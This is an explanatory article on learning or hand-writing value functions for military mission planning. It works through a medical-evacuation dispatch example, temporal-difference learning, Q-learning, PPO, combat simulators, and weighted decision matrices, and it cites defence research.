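# Learning Value Functions for Military Mission Planning by Reinforcement Learning in Simulation

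## What a value function is and how a mission planner uses it

Mission planning means deciding which aircraft, vehicles or units a force will use, where they will go, when, and in what order. A military staff usually draws up several candidate plans, called courses of action (COAs), and compares them before the commander picks one. To help with the comparison, a computer needs a score for each situation a plan might lead to. A value function supplies this score, which is the total reward a side can expect from that situation onward. A program can learn the function by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions repeatedly, usually in a combat simulator, and keeping track of what follows. People can also set the scores themselves, using a formula or a set of weights. Researchers disagree about which approach a planner should rely on.

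*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) defines mission planning as assigning discrete assets to prioritised targets, including routing those assets under changing conditions. The report was written for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces. A good route lowers the risk to the crew and gives the enemy less to observe. Scholl and colleagues tested only one kind of route planning, getting a single group of aircraft through defended airspace. In a broader RAND project, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained programs on highly simplified missions against air defences, in which strike aircraft had to work together with jammers or decoys. Good individual routes are not enough for such missions, because what each aircraft should do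 depends on what the others are doing at the time.

A mission doesn't have to involve attacking a target, either. A dispatcher who sends medical helicopters to casualties is also assigning scarce assets by priority, and a small version of that problem can be described in half a page.

### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

Sutton and Barto give the standard definitions in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process describes a decision-maker who acts in steps. At each step the decision-maker observes the *state*, a description of the situation, and chooses an *action*. The decision-maker then receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. The environment is everything the decision-maker cannot change at will, so in a military problem it includes the weather, the terrain and the enemy. A set of probabilities describes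 how the environment responds, where p(s′, r | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a helicopter is still returning from the last call, the state must include that fact. Otherwise, the value function will assign the same value to two situations with quite different prospects.

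The decision-maker's aim is a large *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on. For a mission with a fixed end a plain sum will do. In an operation with no natural end the sum could grow without limit, so analysts usually shrink later rewards by a *discount*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts, while at 0.99 a reward ten steps later still counts for about nine tenths of its full value.

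A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state or, more generally, with what probability to take each one. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return to expect when starting in that state and following the policy from then on. One way to find it is to start from the same state many times, follow the policy to the end, and average the returns. But the values of neighbouring states also constrain one another, and the Bellman equation says how. In words, the value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of the state expected after it. In symbols, for a policy π:

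v(s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · (r + γ·v(s′))

The outer sum runs over the possible actions and weights each by how often the policy takes it. The inner sum runs over everything that could happen next. For a decision-maker who always takes the best available action, a maximum replaces the outer average. Writing V for the values under best play:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · (r + γ·V(s′))

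Each value depends only on values one step later, so a planner can start at the last step of a mission with a fixed end and work backwards.

### A worked example: one helicopter, two periods

A dispatcher has one medical helicopter for two periods. In each period, an urgent call comes in with probability 0.3, a routine call with probability 0.3, and no call with probability 0.4. Serving an urgent call earns a reward of 10, serving a routine call earns 2, and an unserved call earns nothing. If the helicopter flies in the first period, it is unavailable in the second. Rewards are not discounted, and the dispatcher's only decision is whether to fly or hold.

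Take the last period first. A flight now costs nothing, since no later period remains to miss, and so the dispatcher should accept any call. Before anyone knows whether a call will come, the value of having the helicopter ready is

0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6

A flight that starts with two periods left also takes up the last period, so the dispatcher must compare the reward for flying with the 3.6 that holding preserves.

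| Call, with two periods left | Total if the helicopter flies | Total if it holds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 10 | 3.6 | Fly |
| Routine | 2 | 3.6 | Hold |
| None | not possible | 3.6 | Hold |

The routine call should wait for other transport. Averaging the better choice in each row gives the value of the two-period problem:

0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 5.52

A dispatcher who accepts every call gets 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 5.04 on average. The whole gap of 0.48 comes from accepting routine calls in the first period. These calls arrive with probability 0.3, and accepting one lowers the expected total by 1.6.

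Holding the helicopter earns no immediate reward, but it is still the better choice because of what may come in the next period. That choice also depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.5, the last period is worth only 1.8 when discounted to the first. This is less than the 2 earned by flying the routine patient, so the dispatcher should fly the patient instead of holding.

The Air Force Institute of Technology, a US military graduate school, has produced much fuller versions of the problem. Keneally (2014), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for the Optimal Dispatch of Military Medical Evacuation Assets*, modelled four helicopter units serving four zones, with figures based on US Army operations in Afghanistan. He used the military's own classes of call, in which urgent casualties need evacuation within two hours, priority casualties within four, and routine ones within 24. The reward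 for a flight depends on the number of casualties, how badly hurt they are, and how far the helicopter has to go. A dangerous site may require an armed escort, which can delay the flight. Keneally computed the best policy and found that the obvious rule of sending the closest unit was not always best. As in the two-period example, that rule doesn't account for what the helicopter could have done next.

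In *Examining Military Medical Evacuation Dispatching Policies Utilizing a Markov Decision Process Model*, Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday (2018) also let the dispatcher reject or queue a request. Evacuation improved when the dispatcher considered both how urgent the request was and where the helicopters already in use were.

The structure also appears outside medicine. *Prioritizing emergency evacuations under compounding levels of uncertainty* (2022) models the gates of Kabul airport in August 2021, where US Marines accepted or turned away families who hoped to fly out. The modeled decision depends on the family's priority category and size, the seats left on the aircraft and the time left before departure. The value function quantifies the risk that a high-priority family will later need a seat already given to a low-priority family.

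### What a value takes for granted

People specify the reward, and the value can then be calculated from it for a given environment and policy. In decision theory, *utility* is a number for how much a person prefers one outcome to another, including that person's attitude to risk. Writers sometimes use these terms interchangeably. Keneally, for instance, uses "utility" for what a helicopter receives for serving a call, which Sutton and Barto would call a reward.

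Suppose that a routine call has come in and two periods remain. Flying earns a certain reward of 2. Holding earns 3.6 on average, but four times in ten it earns nothing, because no further call comes and the helicopter has sat idle while a patient waited. A commander can reasonably prefer the certain 2. That commander's utility differs from the expected sum of rewards, and the value function will not reflect the preference unless somebody writes it into the reward. Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should express what people want done, not how to do it, since a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game.

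A value also depends on a policy. The figures 5.52 and 5.04 are for the same helicopter and the same calls, and differ only in how the dispatcher behaves afterwards. If a planning staff plans on 5.52 and then hands the shift to someone who flies to every call, it will fall short even though the calculation was right.

A value function also assumes, less visibly, how the enemy will behave. The 0.3 chance of an urgent call depends on how often the enemy attacks and with what effect. If the enemy waits for the helicopter to leave before attacking, that chance is no longer the same after a flight as after a hold, and all the values change. If attacks become rare, the 3.6 shrinks and the advice to decline routine patients may no longer hold. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, observe that COA analysis today concentrates on friendly plans and gives very little attention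 to how an adversary with its own aims might react. A value function does not correct this on its own, because its assumption about the enemy can also go unexamined.

### Ranking plans, cutting off a search, drawing a map

The simplest use of values is to rank COAs. The dispatcher's plan "serve every call" has a value of 5.04, and "keep the helicopter for urgent calls in the first period" has a value of 5.52, so the second plan ranks higher. For larger operations, a staff can run each plan many times in a simulator and average the results. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces, proposes reinforcement learning in simulation for the related task of validating operational plans. A ranking can be correct even when the values are quite inaccurate. If every estimate were half its true value,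 for example, the plans would stay in the same order.

Values can also score the situations where a look-ahead search stops. A search program works through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess player does, and their number grows fast. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences, before counting chance or the enemy's replies, so the program has to stop before the end and use an estimated value for what remains. In the evacuation example, a dispatcher with two periods left can look one step ahead and use 3.6 for the remainder. Errors in the estimate matter more here, because the search adds it to the rewards earned along the way. If the estimate were 1.8 instead of 3.6, flying the routine patient for a reward of 2 would look like the better choice.

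Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer use a search of this kind, Monte Carlo tree search, to plan medical evacuation at sea, where one aircraft can pass a patient to another by way of a moving ship. The search samples many possible continuations, spending most of its computation on the promising ones, and selects the exchange point and when each aircraft should leave. In such a search, the program can use a value function to estimate the outcome of a continuation instead of simulating the rest of it.

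A third use is mapping good positions. The planner moves one unit from place to place, keeping everything else in the situation constant, computes the value at each place, and colours the map accordingly. Sutton and Barto give a small example on a five-by-five grid. Leaving square A gives a reward of 10, leaving square B gives 5, and bumping into the edge of the grid gives −1. For an agent that moves at random, with a discount of 0.9, square A is worth 8.8, which is less than its reward, because the exit from A leads to the bottom edge, where bumps are likely. Square B is worth 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because its exit leads to a square with better prospects. The worst corner is worth −2.0. A planner could use such a map to decide where to station a helicopter, but the map would be valid only for the policy used to compute it. An agent that moved with a purpose would rarely bump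 into the edge, so the values in the bottom row would be much higher.

### Combat simulators

In the evacuation example, the probabilities were given. For an operation with dozens of units on each side, nobody can write down the probability of every next state, so a combat simulator is used instead. This program models forces, terrain, sensors and weapons, and computes what happens next from each side's orders. Each run produces one possible outcome, and the outcomes of many runs can be averaged.

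The Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM) is a standard simulation tool of the US Department of Defense, and Zhang and colleagues connected it to open-source learning software. One Semi-Automated Forces (OneSAF) is a US Army simulator that focuses on ground combat and represents forces down to the single soldier or vehicle. It is "semi-automated" because software moves the units but a human operator can still give them orders. In a wargame, by contrast, people make the decisions, and the course of events depends on them. A simulator can run without players, so a learning program can repeat the same mission as often as the computer allows. A more detailed model allows fewer repetitions in the same time, and Zhang and colleagues advise tuning a simulator to balance speed against accuracy. Records of past operations could hardly replace simulation because, as they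 point out, air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences, and virtually all of those succeeded.

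## The case for learning values by trial and error in simulation

The dispatcher in the evacuation example calculated the value 3.6 from known probabilities. A program without those probabilities can still arrive at 3.6 by practice. It acts, compares the outcome with its prediction, and corrects the prediction a little. Advocates of learned values want planners to use numbers that come from millions of such corrections. They argue that real operations are too rare and too one-sided to learn from, and that large ones involve more combinations than a staff can examine.

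### Correcting a prediction

The simplest form of the method, temporal-difference learning, keeps one number for each state. After every step the program applies this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state before the step, r is the reward and s′ is the state after the step. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the value of s estimated from r and s′ minus the earlier estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the program corrects.

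Suppose the program practises only on the last period of the evacuation example and accepts any call. The learning rate is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0. No period follows, so V(s′) is 0. In the first run, an urgent call earns 10, and the estimate rises to 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1.0. In the second run, no call comes, and the estimate falls to 1.0 + 0.1 × (0 − 1.0) = 0.9. In the third run, a routine call earns 2, and the estimate rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.9) = 1.01.

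The right answer is 3.6, so three runs are far too few. At a rate of 0.1, the program needs about 22 runs on average to close nine tenths of the gap. Even then the estimate keeps fluctuating, because every urgent call raises it and every quiet period lowers it. It varies around 3.6 with a standard deviation of about 1, and occasionally drops below 2, at which point the program would advise flying the routine patient after all. A rate of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.3, but closing nine tenths of the gap then takes about 230 runs. In a simulator, the extra runs take only computer time.

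The program next simulates the whole two-period mission. Suppose no call comes in the first period. The reward is 0, but the helicopter is still ready with one period left, a state whose value the program has already estimated at 1.01. The value of a ready helicopter with two periods left therefore rises from 0 to 0.1 × (0 + 1.01 − 0) = 0.101. The program made this correction before the mission ended, using one estimate to improve another. Over many runs, such corrections add the value of a late rescue, step by step, to the estimated value of the early decision that made it possible.

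In *Learning from Noisy and Delayed Rewards*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Alt (2012) says that military simulation has a particular need for learning by trial and error. Feedback on a military decision tends to come late and to be partly due to chance, and a learner has to work out which of many earlier decisions deserve the credit or blame. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and Alt regarded it as still open.

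### From values of states to values of actions

The update above measures how good a given policy is. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this the estimation problem, and distinguishes it from the optimal control problem of finding the best policy. Q-learning addresses the second problem by storing a number for each pair of state and action. In the definition that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives, Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The Q-learning update is

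Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Because of the maximum, the program corrects its estimate as though it will take the best action at every step from the next one on, even while it is still experimenting.

For a routine call with two periods left, the estimate for flying climbs towards 2. Once the program has learned the last period, each trial of holding moves the other estimate towards 10, 2 or 0, depending on the next call, and over many trials these values average 3.6. But if the first trial of flying earns 2 and a quiet period follows the first trial of holding, the estimates are 0.2 for flying and 0 for holding. A program that always took the action with the higher estimate would then fly every routine patient and never learn that holding is better. It therefore has to explore, for example by choosing at random in one step out of ten, which a real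 dispatcher could hardly do with real patients.

Learning from random choices is slow in a large scenario, where a useful result may need a long run of sensible actions. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues at the consultancy Frazer-Nash, working for the British defence laboratory Dstl, added a bonus for unfamiliar situations. A neural network predicts the next state, and the bonus grows with the prediction error. As the network improves, the bonus for familiar situations fades, so the learner gains more by exploring unfamiliar ones.

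### Networks, actors and critics

A table with one entry per state soon becomes impossible. Ten units that can each stand on any of 100 map squares already have 10²⁰ arrangements, before anyone counts fuel or ammunition. Researchers therefore replace the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights that takes a description of the state and returns an estimated value. Writing w for the weights, the update becomes

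w ← w + α · [r + γ·v(s′; w) − v(s; w)] · ∇v(s; w)

The prediction error is the same as before. The last factor, the gradient, measures how much each weight influences the estimate for state s, so the weights that contributed most to the error change most. Changing a weight also changes the estimates for other states. The network can therefore estimate the value of a situation that never came up in training, though the update does not guarantee that the estimate is good.

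Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. The actor learns from the *advantage* of each action, which *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) defines as the Q-value of the action minus the value of the state. Suppose the actor flies half of the routine patients in the first period and holds the rest. If the Q-values are 2 for flying and 3.6 for holding, the value of the state is their average, 2.8. Flying then has an advantage of −0.8 and holding +0.8, so training makes holding more likely.

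How much more likely is a delicate matter. The critic's estimates are rough, and a large change based on a few lucky runs can ruin a policy that was working. The ruined policy then collects poor experience, from which it may never recover. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the damage. Let ρ (rho) be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. PPO adjusts the actor to increase the average of

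min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε (epsilon) is often 0.2. In the example, holding has a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage. The expression grows as the probability rises to 0.6 and stays flat after that, so a single update has nothing to gain by going further. If holding really is better, later updates will raise it again.

For a mission planner, the critic is more interesting than the actor because its value estimates could be used to rank courses of action. Yet most of the military experiments report how often the actor wins. A high win rate suggests that the critic was good enough to train the actor, but it does not show that the critic's estimates are correct.

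### Playing both sides

A value learned against one opponent may not hold against another. In one scenario built by Chance and colleagues, for instance, the attacking force always follows the same plan. Self-play removes this restriction by having the program play both sides, so each side faces a harder opponent as the other improves. DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by combining self-play with the tree search described in the previous section.

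In *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments Through Neural Network-Informed Search*, Ganger and Leal (2022) applied the AlphaZero method to a small grid game. Two sides try to pass messages to a receiver and can block each other's channels. The only reward comes at the end, +1 for the side that delivered more and −1 for the other. A policy network proposes actions, a value network estimates who will win, and the search uses both to look ahead 25 times before each move. After every 100 games, the program retrains the value network to predict the final result from recorded positions and the policy network to predict the moves made in them. The new networks replace the previous best only if they win more than 60 per cent of ten games against them. Ganger and Leal trained three agents separately, each for 500 such rounds, or 50,000 games.

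In the harder of two scenarios, a plane holds two messages and a command post holds five. A scripted opponent sends only the plane's two. The trained agents also used the plane to relay the command post's messages, without being programmed to, and by the end they beat the script almost every time. Ganger and Leal concede that the script was relatively weak. They also call the agents' behaviour human-level, but measured it only against the script and the other agents. Every pairing in their tournament finished ten games to nil, so the repeated games may have added little evidence.

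The agents also made some pointless moves, such as transmitting on a channel the receiver could not use. Ganger and Leal think this most likely happened because these moves didn't change who won and the reward didn't account for waste. A more serious limitation for military use is that both sides in the game can see the whole board.

### Why practise in a simulator at all?

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that real missions against air defences are scarce, but the near absence of failures among them may be the worse problem. Suppose an air force has records of fifty missions, all successful. With a reward of 1 for success, every situation in those records gets a value of 1, and a planner cannot rank any of them above another. The records are also likely to be biased, because commanders tend to fly the missions they expect to succeed, and the plans they reject produce no outcomes to learn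 from. In a simulator, the program can fail thousands of times and learn which situations precede failure. However, an air force with few real missions also has little data for checking its simulator.

A second argument for learning is the number of possible combinations of orders. If each unit has five possible actions, as in the scenarios of Chance and colleagues, ten units have almost ten million joint orders for a single step. People handle this complexity by writing rules, like those followed by units in OneSAF, the Army's ground-combat simulator. A slide presentation from SERC, a US research centre for systems engineering, proposes adding reinforcement learning to OneSAF because complex situations need more rules than people can derive. It also claims that a learner can still make decisions in new situations. Alt observed that small sets of reflexive rules limit what simulated forces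 can do and make scenarios slower and more expensive to build.

A RAND report on AI for Air Force command and control lists faster decisions among the potential benefits, along with a greater capacity to handle large and varied data. Training may take days, but a trained network needs only one pass through its formula to return a value, so a staff could get an answer in seconds. This holds only if the new situation falls within what the training covered. If the staff has to retrain the network first, the speed advantage may disappear. Zhang and colleagues expected trained algorithms to handle changes in the number and location of assets fairly easily.

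Advocates also hope that learning will produce plans nobody has written down. Scholl and colleagues attribute the interest in learning to the prospect of "better, faster, or simply unique solutions" for people to consider. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, aims to let the learner try novel methods and to spare experts the many hours they spend inventing tactics and checking them in simulation. The argument is strongest where no expertise exists yet, because anyone asked to write down values would be guessing too. Robbins, in *Discovery of counter IADS swarming autonomy behaviors with machine learning*, turned to reinforcement learning because the armed forces have no established doctrine for fighting with swarms of drones.

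### The RAND experiment of 2020

Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to apply this approach to mission planning. They built their prototype around AFSIM to help develop and evaluate new concepts for air operations. In their simplified missions, a jammer or decoy is valuable for what it enables the strike aircraft to do, so a learner has to work out the value of one unit's action from another unit's success.

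Zhang and colleagues concluded that pure reinforcement learning can be inefficient and prone to learning collapse, in which a policy loses what it had learned. They regarded PPO, which limits each policy update, as recent progress on that problem.

In the simulations, the agents learned to cooperate, with the strike aircraft taking advantage of the jammer's or decoy's effect on a surface-to-air missile system. This showed that trial and error can find a joint plan, though not that the method works at the size of a real mission. Zhang and colleagues said that the computing power and time needed for dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile systems remained unclear, and they expected the burden of simulation to stay a significant obstacle.

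They had obtained the behaviour they were looking for, but their recommendations were cautious. They wrote that future work should concentrate on robust algorithms for several agents at once. They also warned that changing the reward can alter behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, so designers must take care that it captures the commander's intent and attitude to risk. Such a system would need far more testing and fundamental advances in verification before anyone could trust it.

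### What has changed since

By 2025, master's students at the Air Force Institute of Technology were also training agents in AFSIM. Garcia (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Maneuvering and Firing Decisions in SEAD Operations*, returned to the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), the type of mission that RAND had simplified. He modelled an uncrewed aircraft's decisions as a Markov decision process in continuous time, so that events need not fall on fixed steps. AFSIM represented movement in six degrees of freedom, three of travel and three of rotation. Garcia used an actor-critic method in which a neural network approximates the value function, and tried it in three scenarios, starting with a simple one to check that the approach worked. His agent controls only how one aircraft manoeuvres and when it fires, whereas a mission planner also has to decide which aircraft to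 send.

Another thesis from the same year, *Learning To Dogfight* (Wilson, 2025), compared PPO with a double deep Q-network by training two aircraft against two others in AFSIM. A double deep Q-network is a neural form of Q-learning that uses one network to pick the best next action and another to score it, which reduces overestimation of action values. The first phase of training rewarded basics such as altitude, airspeed and closeness to the target, and the second mainly rewarded winning. The table gives the share of engagements in which each method's best policy shot down both opponents.

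| Method | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21.3% | 61.1% |
| Double deep Q-network | 43.1% | 53.4% |

PPO finished ahead, but the Q-learning method had a large lead halfway through, and Wilson thought Q-learning's final policy was more likely to suit different combat situations. Each percentage is for the best policy found after repeated tuning, and an ordinary training run would probably do worse.

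Wilson also used the trained policies to compare settings of the aircraft's laser weapon by average total reward, and found that a wider firing angle raised it significantly. The average total reward from a given start estimates that start's value, so he was in effect ranking two designs by their estimated value under the learned policies. Planners could compare two courses of action in the same way.

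Staged training has become a common answer to the inefficiency that Zhang and colleagues described. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Applied to the Beyond Visual Range Air Combat Maneuvering*, Joseph (2025) trained agents first to fly steadily, then to use weapons, and then to use tactics. The later stages start from a policy that can already keep an aircraft in the air, so fewer runs go to waste. The agents learned to balance firing missiles against evading them. However, people chose the stages and the extra rewards, so what the agents learned depended a good deal on human judgement.

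There is also still a trade-off between speed and detail. Greco (2026), in a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, develops methods in toy environments before moving to a physics-based simulator. Chance and colleagues used two simulators and published the computing demands of each. Command: Modern Operations is a detailed commercial wargame that several armed forces use, while RET is a faster open-source model that leaves out factors such as fuel, fatigue and morale.

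| | Command: Modern Operations | RET |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Coastal defence | Air attack on advancing armour |
| Training steps | 10.8 million | 40 million |
| Copies running in parallel | 3 | 128 |
| Steps per second | 85 | 735 |
| Training and evaluation time | 35.5 hours | 15.9 hours |

The detailed simulator took more than twice as long to produce about a quarter of the experience, partly because the two simulators ran different numbers of parallel copies. Both jobs ran on a single rented cloud machine with one graphics processor, so a small analysis team could use the method.

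The air scenario has about forty units, which approaches the "dozens of platforms" that RAND could not assess in 2020, though with generic equipment and coarse movement on a grid. After 17,587 training games, the learning side won 91 per cent of the time against a stronger force. Chance and colleagues had it play the enemy because they wanted a tool to warn planners how an opponent might answer their course of action. A plan learned in that role can be useful even if it is not the best available, as long as it reveals a danger the staff had missed. Such research remains rare below the level of large headquarters. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which proposes a system for evaluating and generating courses of action under time pressure, finds that very little work has combined simulation with optimisation for tactical units.

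## The case for writing values by hand

In the evacuation example, the learning program needed a couple of hundred simulated runs to reach a fairly steady estimate near 3.6. An experienced dispatcher could write down that a ready helicopter is worth 4. Any value between 2, the reward for a routine call, and 10, the reward for an urgent one, leads to the best policy. A hand-written value can therefore be a poor prediction and still produce the right decisions.

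Another reason people favour hand-designed values is that they want a commander to be able to read each number, know who chose it, and change it.

### Two plans and one weight

Suppose a staff scores two plans from 0 to 1 on mission success and the safety of its own force. Plan A gets 0.9 for success and 0.4 for safety, and plan B gets 0.7 and 0.8. The staff multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results for each plan.

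| Weights (success / safety) | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75 | 0.49 + 0.24 = 0.73 | A |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70 | 0.42 + 0.32 = 0.74 | B |

Plan A offers 0.2 more success and plan B offers 0.4 more safety, so A ranks higher only if the weight on success is above two thirds, which makes a point of success worth more than two points of safety. Officers can debate that trade-off, and whoever chose 0.7 can defend it. If the defence is weak, the staff can change the weight and redo four multiplications. A program trained on a reward with the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would depend on the same human choice, but changing the weights would usually mean training the program again.

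Military doctrine recommends this kind of openness. *AJP-5*, NATO's doctrine for planning operations, advises staffs to use the same criteria and weights for every COA. The commander may choose to compare COAs using free text, one-word ratings or numbers, but should explain the reasons for the final decision, including the risks accepted. Slides from a U.S. Army (2019) webinar on quantitative trade-offs claim that explicit calculation makes value judgements more consistent and shifts discussion from people's positions to how the options perform. In the example, two officers who back different plans might find that they agree on all four scores and disagree only about one weight.

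### The decision matrix and its traps

Many staffs compare plans with a simpler tool, the decision matrix. Schropfer, a US Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review* in 2016, describes the usual version. The staff ranks the plans on each criterion, with 1 for the best, and multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight. The plan with the lowest total is rated best.

Most of Schropfer's article is about how staffs get the weights wrong. Some give the largest weight to the least important criterion, because low numbers are good everywhere else in the matrix. Others make one weight so large that nothing else counts. In his example, plan A ranks first on the most important criterion, with a weight of 6, and second on three others, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Plan B has the opposite ranks, so both total 18, and the staff breaks the tie in favour of A. Lowering the largest weight from 6 to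 5 gives 17 for A and 16 for B, so B wins with the lower total. Schropfer wants the largest weight to be at least 1 less than the sum of the rest. His rule keeps the lesser criteria relevant, but a commander may believe that one criterion outweighs all the others together.

The rule also fits poorly with newer advice. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired US Army major, tells planners to compare COAs on two to four major risks, preferably three. Risks to the mission always get more weight than risks to the force, and the planner decides how much more. Suppose a planner gives one mission risk a weight of 3 and two force risks a weight of 1 each. If the staff scores two plans by rank, the plan that does better on the mission risk will win, however badly it does on the force risks.

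Brender lets planners use measurements as well as ranks. If one plan protects the force for sixty minutes and another for thirty, a matrix of ranks shows only that the first is better. But he wants every risk to be countable, so he tells planners to leave out factors like public sentiment and the enemy's resolve, which may worry the commander most.

Ranking has another weakness, which is that adding a third plan can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose two criteria have weights of 3 and 2, and the lowest total wins. Plan A ranks first and second on them, for a total of 7, and plan B ranks second and first, for a total of 8, so A wins. Now the staff adds plan C, which is worst on the first criterion and falls between B and A on the second. A drops to third on the second criterion and its total rises to 9, while C totals 13. B stays at 8 and wins, although nobody has changed their mind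 about A or B. Brender complains that staffs often prepare the plan the commander already wants and add two throwaways, and in a matrix like this one a throwaway plan can change which of the others wins.

### Weights and ranges

Multi-attribute value theory replaces the ranks with measured scores. The value of a plan with results x₁ to xₙ on n criteria is

V(x) = w₁·v₁(x₁) + w₂·v₂(x₂) + … + wₙ·vₙ(xₙ)

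Each function v converts a raw result, such as minutes to evacuation, to a scale from 0 for the worst result under consideration to 1 for the best. The scale can be uneven, since the first ten minutes saved may matter more than the next ten. The weights w add up to 1. *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (2015) explains that defence analysts need such a method because no market sets a price for a unit of deterrence or security. The analysts therefore cannot convert all the benefits to money, as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires.

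The weights are harder to set than they look. Parnell and Trainor (2009) warn that a weight depends both on how important a criterion is and on how widely the results vary, and that many analysts consider only importance. In the example of the two plans, weights of 0.6 for success and 0.4 for safety favoured B. If an analyst stretches both scales so that the worse plan scores 0 and the better one scores 1, A gets 1 for success and 0 for safety, and B gets the reverse. With the old weights, A now wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although the plans have not changed. To correct this, the analyst must multiply each weight by the difference between the plans' original scores, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for success and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for safety. The weights are about 0.43 and 0.57 when rescaled to add up to 1, and B wins as before.

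*Swing weighting* asks the commander to compare improvements across each criterion's full range. The analyst describes a plan with the worst result on every criterion and asks which one the commander would most like to raise to its best. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and the commander rates the others against it. If raising safety from 0.4 to 0.8 gets 100 points and raising success from 0.7 to 0.9 gets 75, dividing each score by their total of 175 gives the same weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

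With three or more criteria, adding the scores also assumes *preferential independence*, which means that the commander's trade-offs within any group of criteria stay the same whatever the results on the rest. A commander who would give up some safety for a little more success in a fast operation must accept the same exchange in a slow one. Two criteria require a stronger condition, and it is enough that a given gain on one is worth the same at every level of the other. An analyst can test for independence by asking the same trade-off question twice, with a different result on another criterion each time. If the commander's answers differ, a plain sum is the wrong formula.

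### Limits that no score can outweigh

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. In operations research, a planner can prevent this by adding constraints. If the commander requires a safety score of at least 0.5, plan A is ruled out whatever the weights. If the commander requires 0.85, both plans are ruled out, and the staff must either find another plan or ask the commander to lower the minimum.

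For some problems, a planner can also prove that no better plan exists. Suppose a medical unit has 6 flight hours left, with two urgent and five routine calls waiting. An urgent call takes 2 hours and is worth 10 points, and a routine call takes 1 hour and is worth 2. The best plan serves both urgent calls and two routine ones, using all 6 hours for a total of 24 points.

We can confirm that no plan earns more than 24 by assigning each flight hour a value of 2. A routine call then earns no more than the value of the hours it uses, and an urgent call earns 6 more than the value of its hours. The hours are worth at most 12 in total, and the two urgent calls add at most another 12, so no plan can earn more than 24. Solvers for linear problems use the same idea with thousands of variables. A reviewer who distrusts the solver can check the values assigned to the hours without repeating the search.

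Scholl and colleagues describe this as solving "well-posed" problems, in which planners have stated the objective, the options and the limits. They found that AI typically did worse than such methods. However, the proof covers only the problem as written. If a routine call actually takes two hours, rather than the time stated in the problem, the proof doesn't show that 24 is the best answer.

### Rules and battle records

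Experts can also write values and decisions as rules. A rule engine holds a list of if-then statements and a description of the current situation. It finds the rules whose conditions match, selects one by an order of priority that its authors set, carries out the action, and updates the description. Three rules are enough for the two-period evacuation example:

- If the helicopter is ready and the call is urgent, fly.
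- If the call is routine and two periods remain, hold.
- If the call is routine and one period remains, fly if the helicopter is ready.

These rules choose actions, but a rule can also score a plan, for example by subtracting 3 points if no helicopter stays in reserve. The engine can log every rule it applies, so a reviewer can trace a bad decision to one rule and its author.

Rule sets become harder to manage as they grow. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million combinations, and rules written years apart may match the same situation but require opposite actions. The order of priority then determines which rule applies, perhaps in a way that nobody considered. This is why SERC proposed adding learning to OneSAF.

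Trevor Dupuy, a US Army officer and military historian, used the historical record instead. *Aggregating Actor-Critic Value Functions to Support Military Decision-Making* (Vasankari and Virtanen, 2025) describes his model, the QJM, as a way to predict future battles by analyzing past ones and to examine which factors influenced the results. The model multiplies the strength of each side's weapons by factors for circumstances such as terrain, weather and posture, and compares the two products. Because the factors are multiplied rather than added, one bad circumstance reduces the value of everything else.

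Dupuy's approach partly avoids a problem that Zhang and colleagues raised about air missions, where the record contains almost no failures. Battle records do include failures, because one side's victory is the other's defeat. But they contain little about new weapons, and people still have to judge what each factor was worth.

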